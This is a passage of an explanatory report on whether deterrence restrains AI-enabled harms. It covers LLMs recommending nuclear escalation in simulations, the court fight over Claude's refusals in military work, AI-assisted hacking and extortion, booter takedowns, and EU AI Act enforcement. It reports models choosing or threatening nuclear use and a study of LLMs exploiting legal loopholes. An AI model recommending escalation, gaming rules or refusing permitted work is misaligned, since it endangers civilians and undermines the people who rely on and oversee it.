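*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) instead asked eight models single multiple-choice questions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country and the wording. When the models had to decide how far to escalate, they chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of answers, and either to threaten or to use them in 8 to 23 per cent, depending on the model.

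Payne's much higher figures partly reflect the length of the games, which averaged about 16 turns. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2 per cent of turns, it would use them at least once in about 28 per cent of games of that length. The rest of the difference is probably because Payne's models had an opponent and could lose.

For someone relying on such advice, inconsistency may be as worrying as aggression. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times. On escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1, the highest that Elbaum and Panter tried, so a lower setting might have produced more consistent answers. Consistency does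 not guarantee restraint, however, as Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

These experiments can show that a model will sometimes recommend a nuclear attack and that small changes in the question can alter its advice, but not how often a government would follow that advice. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, although Payne cites an earlier study in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warn that officials might still come to follow an AI's advice with little thought, which would make human control about as meaningful as a 20-second check.

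### What existing law requires

The laws of war apply to AI weapons as they do to any others. Attackers must distinguish between civilians and military targets. They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and they must take precautions. None of these rules sets a maximum error rate.

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but accept that the basic rules on distinction and proportionality bind them. What is feasible depends on the circumstances. A crew under missile attack has seconds to decide, while officers who plan to bomb a house usually have longer. Using a system that is wrong one time in ten is not automatically illegal if people check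 its suggestions properly. A commander who knew the error rate and skipped a feasible check would be much harder to defend.

Punishing someone for a machine's mistake is also difficult. Prosecutors at the International Criminal Court generally have to prove intent and knowledge. If a drone attacks a bus nobody told it to attack, there may be no one who meant to hit civilians.

National rules can be more specific. The US defence department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and, for many autonomous weapons, approval by senior officials before development and again before use. But it doesn't define "appropriate", and the deputy secretary can waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need, which is also when the temptation to use an unfinished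 weapon is greatest. The department can also rewrite the directive at any time.

### When the supplier sets the limits

In 2026 the same department, which now calls itself the Department of War, clashed with Anthropic over whether a supplier may add its own limits. Anthropic let the military use its Claude models, with two exceptions. According to Open Magazine's *The Claude War*, the company prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and killing without human involvement, while the department demanded permission for every lawful use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons.

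In March the department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which allowed it to bar contractors from using Claude in their work for it. Anthropic challenged both decisions. In August a federal court in California found the first decision invalid. The court also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

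On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second decision, a ruling that Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called a victory for President Trump and the Pentagon. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two rulings can coexist because the law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers "any person". The government therefore did not have to show in Washington that Anthropic was hostile. One of the three judges disagreed and would have required malicious intent.

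The appeals court's reasoning depended on reliability. According to the government's evidence, Claude had declined to help researchers at one agency with some questions, and Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation as a breach of its terms. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the department feared people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and that the court found this fear reasonable. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that Anthropic had since resolved the refusals. Anthropic has challenged the ruling.

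Each side worried about a different kind of unreliability. Anthropic feared a model might kill the wrong people, and the department feared it might not act when ordered to. The department has a fair argument that an elected government, not a company, should decide which lawful weapons its soldiers use. But the law leaves a lot open, and a developer may know its model's faults better than the buyer does. Neither ruling decided whether Claude was fit to control a weapon.

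Under the appeals court's reasoning, other suppliers that keep such limits could also lose contracts to companies that drop them. The reasoning could affect the law-following agents that O'Keefe and colleagues propose as well, because an agent that refused an illegal order would interrupt an operation in much the way the department feared.

### The United Nations talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and decides by consensus. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. By September, American and Russian opposition had made diplomats doubt that the talks would succeed, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*.

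The talks ended in Geneva on 21 November with a promise to keep working. *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The compromise gives a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the group may also recommend whether the instrument should be binding, so a treaty remains possible.

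The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or directly target people, and to restrict all others. The ban on unpredictable weapons would cover many risky systems, and would need a test for how predictable a weapon must be. The crisis simulations show how much a model's behaviour can vary even when the question stays the same.

In a committee of the UN General Assembly in October, 163 states supported a call for negotiations. Farge reports that some observers and former military officials want states to consider negotiating outside the convention, where no single country could block them. Supporters of the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines did this, and most countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. An autonomous weapons treaty without those three would leave out much of the world's military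 AI.

### Why some arms bans hold

The same convention has produced one fairly successful ban. In 1995 its members prohibited laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The ban has no inspectors, yet no army is known to have used such lasers systematically in war. Armies give up little by complying, because they have other ways of stopping an enemy soldier and may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable sensors.

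The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, had no inspectors either, but the Soviet Union broke it. Soon after signing, it set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that hid much of a weapons programme employing tens of thousands of people. Soviet officials reportedly assumed that the United States was cheating too, although President Nixon had ended the American programme in 1969. This amounts to a q close to 100 per cent in the payoff table, and without inspections the Americans could not convincingly show them otherwise.

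The programme also continued for more than a decade after anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned much of the programme's scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. A state that wants a weapon badly enough may accept deaths among its own citizens, especially if it can hide the cause.

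Neither treaty had inspections, so verification can't explain why one held and the other failed. The more likely explanation is that armies saw little use for blinding lasers, while Soviet leaders thought germ weapons were worth having. Inspections can still help when a weapon is useful. By 2023, inspectors had confirmed that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes. But Syria kept using chemical weapons after it joined in 2013.

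A weapon's military usefulness can also change after states sign a treaty banning it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, began leaving the landmine treaty in 2025 because they wanted mines for their defence.

A ban on autonomous weapons would be fragile because the weapons are useful and violations are hard to detect. If Bondar's figures are roughly right, terminal guidance makes a cheap drone several times as effective. Inspectors could count drones, but a software update can make a remotely piloted drone choose its own targets without changing how it looks. Records of each attack might show whether a person had approved it, but few armies would hand them over during a war. Armed forces would give up much less under a narrower ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, since most nuclear states already say that they want people to make that decision.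 This ban would be just as hard to verify, but governments would have less reason to cheat.

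## Does the threat of punishment deter criminals who use AI?

In *Crime and Punishment* (1968), the economist Gary Becker treated crime as a choice that people make by weighing what they could gain against what they could lose. An offence pays when

G > p × C

where G is the gain, p is the chance of punishment, and C is what the punishment would cost the offender, including fines, lost earnings and time in prison. Suppose a theft of data would bring in $100,000, and a conviction would cost the thief the equivalent of $5 million. If the chance of punishment is 0.5 per cent, the expected penalty is $25,000 and the theft pays. If the chance is 3 per cent, the expected penalty is $150,000 and the theft does not pay. The thief breaks even at 2 per cent.

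A government that can't raise the chance above 0.5 per cent could instead try to raise the cost of a conviction above $20 million. But many offenders are judgment-proof (they can't pay for the harm they cause), so a larger fine makes no difference to them. Delay also weakens a penalty. If the thief discounts future losses by 20 per cent a year and the punishment comes after five years, a loss of $5 million counts as only about $2 million today. A 3 per cent chance of punishment is then an expected loss of about $60,000, which is low enough to make the theft profitable again.

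### Certainty and severity

In Becker's formula, doubling the chance of punishment has the same effect as doubling its severity, but real offenders seem to respond more to the chance. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) and concluded that the certainty of arrest deters people much more than the severity of the sentence. Chalfin and McCrary largely agreed in *Criminal Deterrence* (2017), finding considerable evidence that more police reduce crime, but far less that harsher sentences do.

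Two studies of ordinary crime illustrate how differently police presence and longer sentences can affect offending. After a bomb attack on a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in 1994, the government posted police officers outside Jewish and Muslim buildings across the city. Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2004) found that car thefts fell by about 75 per cent on the guarded blocks, relative to unguarded ones, but found little or no effect one or two blocks away. Lee and McCrary (2017) studied young people in Florida around their 18th birthday, when they begin to face adult courts and much longer sentences. Offending fell by only about 2 per cent, too little to distinguish from no change.

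Part of the explanation may be that offenders in Becker's model know both p and C, while most people know neither. A car thief can see a police officer on the corner but has probably never read a sentencing guideline. Offenders also learn from experience, so someone who has escaped arrest ten times may think the risk is close to zero even if it isn't.

Some criminals consider their likely punishment too late for it to deter them. The Dong-Ilbo's *Police bust AI-powered K-pop ticket scalping ring* (2026) describes a South Korean group that used AI tools to write programs for grabbing concert tickets. As the police closed in, its ringleader asked ChatGPT how likely he was to be detained, and whether hiring a lawyer and surrendering would help. The group had already been paying attention to the police, however. It ran a chat room where 1,309 participants exchanged their programs and news of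 enforcement. Such people may respond to a visible rise in the risk of arrest, though in this case they seem to have used the news to avoid the police and carry on.

### A treaty and attacks in 106 countries

The best evidence on cybercrime comes from distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Researchers can count these attacks from the traces they leave, whereas thefts are harder to count because victims often hide them or never notice them.

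*Cybercrime Deterrence and International Legislation* (Hui, Kim and Wang, 2017) used such counts to test the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, also called the Budapest Convention. Its members must outlaw hacking and related offences and help one another with investigations. The paper examined attacks on 106 countries over 177 days between 2004 and 2008. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, 23 of these countries had joined the convention, 12 of them with reservations, which exempt a country from parts of a treaty.

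Enforcing the convention reduced attacks by at least 11.8 per cent on average. Attacks fell by as much as 68.7 per cent in countries without reservations, but did not fall in countries with them. Opting out of preserving stored computer data for other countries' investigators mattered in particular. This fits the evidence on certainty of punishment, because preserved data makes an attacker easier to trace, however severe the sentence.

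But attacks rose in countries that did not enforce the convention, which suggests that crime was displaced to other targets. Suppose two countries each suffer 1,000 attacks, and one joins the convention. Its attacks fall by 11.8 per cent, to 882. If half of the missing 118 attacks move to the other country, the total falls by only 59, or about 3 per cent. If they all move, the convention protects its member without reducing the total. Hui and colleagues thought the overall deterrent effect of such piecemeal enforcement was ambiguous at best.

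The study has other limits. Countries choose whether to join a treaty, and those that take cybercrime seriously may have improved their network security at the same time. The data are also nearly two decades old. Still, attackers who switched targets when a country began to cooperate with others must have had some idea of the risk, so the result is hard to reconcile with the view that cybercriminals ignore the law entirely.

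### Arrests, takedowns and warnings

Many people who launch DDoS attacks have no technical skill. They pay a website called a booter, typically $10 to $20 a month, to do it for them. Like AI hacking tools, booters let beginners carry out attacks that once took expertise.

In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues compared several ways of policing this market. They used decoy servers to count attacks, since attackers mistook these for machines that could amplify their traffic, and checked the results against the totals that booters advertise. They modelled the number of attacks each week from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for the seasons and a rising trend, and looked for periods when attacks fell well below the expected level. Five such periods matched events in the news. The last column below shows the average fall multiplied by its length in weeks, a rough measure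 of how many normal weeks' worth of attacks each event may have prevented.

| Event | Average fall in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter market, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| Sentencing linked to the vDOS booter, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks | 0.7 |
| Takedown of Webstresser, the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
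| Sentencing of an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks | 3.2 |
| FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |

The Mirai sentencing seems to have had a large effect, but Collier and colleagues were reluctant to attribute the fall in attacks to it, because the apparent effect varied widely between countries and other events around that time may have disrupted the market. Other sentences made no visible difference. Attacks did not fall significantly after a British court sentenced the teenager behind the booter Titaniumstresser to 24 months in April 2017. Collier and colleagues concluded that court cases have no consistent effect. They were also cautious about the other rows, because they found the falls first and then looked for events to explain them, so some of the matches may be coincidences.

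Closing the forum's market may have prevented the most attacks. It didn't require a trial, and the immediate cause was a phone call between the forum's owner and an FBI agent. The closure removed the place where customers found and compared booters. That would work even on someone who didn't fear punishment, so it isn't deterrence in Becker's sense. Taking down a website also works without fear, so a fall in attacks after a police operation doesn't show how much of the fall was due to fear.

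Warnings had a surprisingly strong effect. From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency ran Google advertisements warning people in the UK who searched for booters that DDoS attacks are illegal. The number of attacks had been growing in both Britain and the United States during 2017. While the advertisements ran, growth stopped in Britain but sped up slightly in the United States. Growth in Britain resumed a few months after the campaign ended. Later campaigns in other European countries had mixed results.

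Collier and colleagues think the advertisements undermined a belief common among users that booting was harmless and practically legal. They argue that this differs from classical deterrence, in which people recalculate their risks. The two explanations may be closer than they suggest, because someone who thinks an act is legal puts the chance of punishment at zero, and a warning raises that estimate.

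Enforcement can also backfire. After the Dutch police led the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled for four weeks, probably in revenge. In September 2016 an author of Mirai published its source code, apparently because he feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy. Three weeks later, a network of machines infected with Mirai disrupted Twitter, PayPal and Netflix. Someone who fears arrest over an AI hacking tool might likewise publish it, so that having a copy is weaker evidence against them.

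### What happened when the police came back

The police tried a larger operation four years later. On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 booters, half of those operating at the time, and prosecutors charged six people in the United States. In May 2023 the authorities seized the addresses of 11 booters, nine of which they had already targeted in December. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, measured the operation's effects using web traffic to the seized sites, messages between users and four sets of attack data.

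Attacks fell by 20 to 40 per cent after the December seizures, but only for about six weeks. By the measure in the table, that is 1.2 to 2.4 weeks' worth of attacks, less than the FBI's smaller 2018 operation seems to have prevented. Even this may overstate the effect of the seizures, because attacks often fall around Christmas anyway. The May seizures had no significant effect.

Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 returned, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 in the second wave returned. The returning sites attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits, yet the total number of attacks recovered. Vu and colleagues suggest that customers moved to new booters or other methods. The two largest booters, which claimed over half of all advertised attacks, also survived both waves.

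The operation drove some people out of the business. Of the 23 booters that never returned, most closed without explanation, but one operator described the income as risky and unsustainable, and another offered the site's source code for sale. Those who stayed were probably more committed or harder to reach, which may be why the second wave had so little effect. Repeated enforcement may therefore have a smaller effect each time, unless the police find a new way to reach the people who remain.

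To make customers distrust every booter, the NCA also set up fake ones that let people register and then warned them that they were dealing with the police. These sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest faded within a week or so. Users of a large hacking forum were more likely to describe DDoS attacks as illegal and to expect arrests than five years earlier, but this change in attitude did not keep attacks down.

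In *Taking Down Booters*, a Light Blue Touchpaper blog post about the study, the researchers argue that short disruptions are still worthwhile, especially in school holidays, when attacks are most common. They would consider it a success if booting became a niche activity for committed criminals instead of a casual one for teenagers.

### What AI changes

No study yet seems to measure whether the threat of punishment deters AI-assisted crime, and one would be difficult to carry out. The booter researchers had years of weekly counts from before each police operation, but nobody has a comparable series for AI-assisted attacks, and victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI. Improving models would also hide any effect. If better models raise the number of attacks by 50 per cent while arrests cut it by 20 per cent, the total still rises by 20 per cent. Researchers could start by counting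 the ARTEX control panels visible online before and after major arrests.

The booter studies are the closest evidence so far, and they suggest that inexperienced offenders may be the easiest to deter. Many booter customers were young and believed that they were doing nothing illegal, and hardly any hid their internet address when visiting the seized sites. AI brings more people like this into hacking. Some may not realise that testing a stranger's website with an AI agent is a crime, and a warning at the right moment might stop them. Others know that they are breaking the law and use AI because it saves them work.

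Takedowns may work less well against AI tools than against booters. A booter's customers need its website, but a criminal who has downloaded an agent framework and an open-weight model can keep using both after the police close the site that offered them. Resellers of stolen AI access are more like booters, since their customers depend on a continuing service. In early 2025 Microsoft used a civil lawsuit to seize a website belonging to one such group, which it calls Storm-2139, and named four alleged members in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It would be useful to know how long the disruption lasted and where the customers went.

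More offences could also overwhelm the police and lower every offender's risk of arrest. If the police can solve 30 cases a year and there are 1,000 offences, each offender has a 3 per cent chance of arrest, which is enough to deter the thief in the first example. If AI attracts new offenders and offences rise to 6,000, the chance falls to 0.5 per cent, which is too low to deter the thief.

The result is similar if the original 1,000 offenders each commit six offences. Each still has about a 3 per cent chance of arrest over the year, but gains six times as much. With a gain of $600,000 and an expected penalty of about $150,000, crime is profitable unless courts punish the extra offences much more heavily. ARTEX already lets even small groups expand in this way, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

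AI can increase what the police are able to do as well. It also leaves them more evidence, as the exposed servers described earlier show. But evidence only helps if it leads to a punishment, so it is useful to split Becker's p into three parts:

p = chance of identification × chance of arrest once identified × chance of conviction once arrested

Suppose that careless use of AI gives investigators a 40 per cent chance of identifying an offender. If the offender lives in the same country and the other two chances are each 90 per cent, p is about 32 per cent. If the offender lives abroad and the chance of arrest falls to 1 per cent, p is 0.36 per cent, and a $5 million punishment has an expected cost of $18,000. Identifying more offenders is of little use if the police can't reach them.

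Punishment may also do little to make criminals choose safer AI. Suppose a thief could spend $2,000 on controls that stop an agent from crashing a hospital's computers. Without them, there is a 10 per cent chance of a crash, which would add $1 million to the penalty if the thief were convicted. If the chance of punishment is 0.5 per cent, the extra expected penalty is 0.005 × 0.1 × $1,000,000, or $500, so the thief saves money on average by leaving out the controls. American and British computer-crime laws already cover reckless damage, so a hacker can't escape responsibility just by saying that the agent did something unexpected. But the penalty for carelessness, like the penalty for theft, depends on the small chance of arrest.

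### The South Korean ring

Arrests for AI-assisted crime are still uncommon enough to make the news. In February 2025, Japanese police arrested three boys aged 14 to 16 who had allegedly used ChatGPT to improve a program for breaking into a mobile phone company's system. The same month, Europol announced 25 arrests in an international operation against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. Europol said a lack of national laws on such images had made the investigation harder, so offenders in some countries may have had no clear penalty to fear.

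The most detailed case involves the South Korean data-theft group mentioned earlier. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* calls the arrests the country's first in a large-scale AI-assisted hacking case. The alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old man, had not studied computing but had once carried out mock attacks for a security company. According to Segye Ilbo's *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*, he also used the AI penetration-testing system seen in the recent attacks on South Korean banks. The newspaper doesn't name the system, but the description fits ARTEX. Police attribute 60 of the more than 90 break-ins to AI, so the 8.2 million stolen records also include data from earlier, more conventional attacks.

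The order of events casts some doubt on the idea that arrests deter. Police began investigating in June 2026, after a victim complained, and started arresting accomplices in July. In late August, the ringleader started using generative AI and began hacking a wider range of organisations indiscriminately. He may not have known about the arrests, since an accomplice had recruited some of the helpers through Telegram. If he did know, they did not stop him from expanding the operation. Police arrested him on 15 October.

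The arrests seem to owe more to ordinary police work and the group's own methods than to any mistake by the AI. Even when AI automates a break-in, extortionists still have to contact their victims and collect the money. This group had people phone and text the victims' employees to press them to pay, and police caught these accomplices first. They then traced the ringleader through the victims' server logs. Police say an internal AI system for analysing logs and other evidence helped them arrest all seven suspects within four months.

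The group also failed at extortion. The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026) reports that the group demanded 360 million won (about $272,000) from 38 organisations, an average of about $7,200 each. Only one is known to have paid, and it paid just 300,000 won, according to Cybernews' *South Korea hackers net $226 from extortion attempt*. Police are still checking whether other victims paid without telling them. Even if all 38 had paid in full, seven people would have shared less than $40,000 each. Under Becker's formula, people who knew these odds would not have committed the crime, but the group's members evidently overestimated the gain, underestimated the risk, or both.

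The ticket ring did much better before its arrest, making about 7.1 billion won ($5.3 million) by reselling more than 33,000 tickets. The Dong-A Ilbo reports that police began a crackdown in August 2025, first arresting resellers at concert venues, where they were easy to reach, and then working up to the organisers. By March 2026 they had caught 16 suspects, but one of the people who led the software development, a job he could do from anywhere, had fled abroad, and police were seeking him through Interpol.

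### An identified suspect abroad

The attacks on South Korean banks show that an AI user can leave a lot of evidence behind and still avoid arrest. The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026) reported in early October that the attacker was still unknown. Lim Jong-in, a security professor at Korea University, warned against blaming China just because investigators had found a Chinese-language tool, since anyone can download it.

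The attacker left records of conversations with AI models in folders open on the internet, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*. In one conversation, the user asked for help finding places to sell stolen Korean data. In another, the user asked the AI to write a résumé presenting the results of the hacking campaign and supplied personal details for it. Researchers thought the details probably belonged to the attacker but could not prove it.

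The security firm CrowdStrike said the suspect was probably a 26-year-old man in Guangdong, China. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates* reports that the man denied involvement and said someone had stolen his identity. This kind of evidence can be faked, because a careful criminal could give an AI model another person's name and leave the records for investigators to find. Logpresso, a Korean security firm, found evidence that the suspect had been active in a Chinese DDoS-for-hire group. If so, he moved from a business that the police have spent years trying to disrupt to one where AI made up for his limited technical skill.

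South Korean police can't simply arrest someone in Guangdong. Chinese law does not allow China to extradite its citizens, so any trial would probably have to take place there. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry said she was unfamiliar with the case and that China opposes hacking and cracks down on it.

### The UN convention

The Budapest Convention does not help with such cases, because neither China nor Russia has joined it. The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime could bring them into a common system. The UN General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, after negotiations that Russia initiated. More than 70 states and organisations, including China, Russia, Britain and the European Union but not the United States, signed it when it opened in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the 40th ratification, and by early 2026 it was still far short of 40.

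The convention requires its members to outlaw offences such as illegal access to computers and online fraud, whether or not they involve AI. Members must also run contact points around the clock, preserve data when another member asks, and share electronic evidence of serious crimes, defined as those with a maximum sentence of at least four years. A country that refuses to extradite its own citizen solely because of nationality must, if asked, pass the case to its own prosecutors. In the three-part formula, better evidence would raise the chance of identification, and extradition or a trial at home would raise the chances of arrest and conviction.

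How much this helps will depend on how countries respond to requests. Members may refuse assistance that they think would harm their sovereignty or security, and a government that employs or tolerates hackers could use this exception to protect them. In Hui and colleagues' study, countries that joined the earlier convention but opted out of parts of it saw no fall in attacks, so the number of signatures is a poor guide to the likely effect.

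Human rights groups and technology companies worry instead that governments will cooperate too readily. Many countries have broad laws that treat criticism of the government or legitimate security research as serious crimes, and the convention could help them obtain evidence from abroad. Members may refuse a request they believe is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, but they don't have to. Narrower grounds for refusal would make it harder for states to shelter criminals, but also harder to protect dissidents.

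## Do laws and agreements restrain AI developers?

A company that trains frontier models can't hide the way a hacker can. It has a registered name, bank accounts, well-known employees, paying customers, and data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. A state can fine the company, question its managers, cut it off from customers or inspect its buildings. States can therefore usually identify an offender, but they have more difficulty noticing a violation, showing that the conduct broke a rule, and setting a penalty that outweighs the company's gain.

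### The rules at the end of 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules. It covers providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and include all the leading language models. The providers' duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), every provider must document its models and publish a summary of the training material. Providers of the most advanced models must also address large-scale risks, including cyberattacks and loss of control. In the United States, California and New York have passed narrower laws for the largest developers.

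| Law | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Document models; for the most advanced, test them, reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2026 |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
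| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |

The Commission's AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that some requests concerned safety, security and outside testing, while others went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety questions. It can fine a provider for a false or incomplete answer, and it can run its own evaluation of the model if the answers are unsatisfactory. The Commission does not seem to have fined any provider under these rules so far.

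### When a fine is too small

A developer with an annual turnover of €10 billion would face a maximum fine of 3 per cent, or €300 million. If it sees a 50 per cent chance of receiving that fine, the expected cost is €150 million, and breaking the rule is profitable if it brings in more than that. If skipping six months of testing would bring in €1 billion in profit from new customers, the developer would not be deterred even if it were certain to receive the maximum fine.

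The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a company's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, regardless of what the company gained by breaking the rule. The €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in theory lose 30 per cent of it. The Commission would probably impose a smaller fine, because it must keep fines proportionate.

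Losing access to customers can cost a developer much more than a fine. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). If the developer in the example earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU, six months off the market would cost it €1.25 billion in revenue, over four times the maximum fine. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, and thinks an order to stop using a system could hurt more than a fine (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026).

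This fits the race model described earlier, in which punishment made no difference if the developer could still win the prize. A suspension could keep the developer from winning. But it would disrupt the hospitals, banks and other firms that depend on the AI model, so the Commission might hesitate to impose one, and developers may expect that.

Heavy punishment can also do harm. In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) extended their race model so that safe developers could slow down an unsafe rival by slowing themselves down too. If the punishment was severe enough to stop both, safe conduct spread throughout the "dilemma zone", where everyone would be better off being careful. But where the risks were low, punishment could hold back useful development. Rewarding careful developers by helping them move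 faster avoided this problem in several scenarios. A government could similarly give developers access to public computing power if they pass an inspection, though this would not attract a company that expects to win without it.

### Developers that cannot pay for the damage

People who sue a company can't recover more than it owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that people who can't pay for all the harm they might cause take too little care, do risky things too often and have little reason to buy insurance.

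Even a rich AI developer can be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes, if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a developer with assets of €5 billion has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing €100 billion of damage. The expected harm is €1 billion a year, but the developer can lose no more than its assets, so its expected loss is only €50 million. A safety measure that costs €200 million a year and halves the risk would prevent €500 million of expected harm a year. It would save the developer only €25 million, so the developer has no financial reason to adopt it.

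Compulsory insurance could change this. An insurer that covers €40 billion of damage would expect to pay €400 million a year without the safety measure and €200 million with it. If it lowers the premium accordingly, the measure pays for itself. This works only if insurers can judge how risky a model is and have enough money to pay claims. Operators of American nuclear power stations must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, which together provide about $16 billion. That is less than half of the €40 billion in the example, and insurers know far more about reactors than about AI agents.

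Courts could also make developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that the developer had risked a much larger one that it could not have paid for. In the example, the developer's assets fall €95 billion short of covering the damage. If about 20 smaller accidents happen for every catastrophe, courts would need to award €4.75 billion in punitive damages for each smaller accident to make up the difference.

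Weil's proposal seems designed for accidents like the Hugging Face incident, where the actual damage was small compared with what similar agents might do elsewhere. But the US Supreme Court has said that the constitution will rarely allow punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation. For an accident that did €10 million of damage, the limit would be about €90 million. The proposal could work in full only if American courts treated AI accidents as an exception.

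### Moving to another country

A developer that moves to a country with weaker rules is still subject to the EU's AI Act if it sells to European customers. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act covers any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, and also systems whose output people use in the EU. Leaving the European market makes sense only if compliance costs more than the profit from European sales. A developer that moves also needs skilled staff and a large supply of chips and power, and few countries can offer all three.

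The EU's control over its market does not restrain every developer. A developer outside Europe that sells only in its own country can ignore European law, and so can an anonymous group that publishes a model's weights for free. The EU could stop companies within its borders from offering such a model, but people could still download copies. If the developer has no property or customers in Europe, the Commission would have to rely on another government to collect a fine.

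Developers can also do less than regulators would like while remaining subject to the EU's AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others signed the voluntary code of practice, which sets out ways to comply with the Act. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Both still have to obey the Act, but the Commission has to check their compliance in some other way.

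### Gaps in the wording

A company can defeat a rule's purpose without risking a fine if it follows the rule's wording. Nvidia, for example, designed the A800 chip for China to fall just below the American export limit. The AI Act may have a larger gap, because it exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. OpenAI could argue that the exemption covers the July test.

Finding legal loopholes once took expensive lawyers, but AI could make it much cheaper. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 32 simulated settings from real rules whose loopholes lawmakers later closed. One used an American rule that lets executives trade their company's shares under a plan made in advance. Before regulators added a waiting period, executives could make a plan and trade almost immediately. Another used the "Texas two-step", in which a company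 moves its legal liabilities into a new subsidiary that then files for bankruptcy, a quick way to become judgment-proof.

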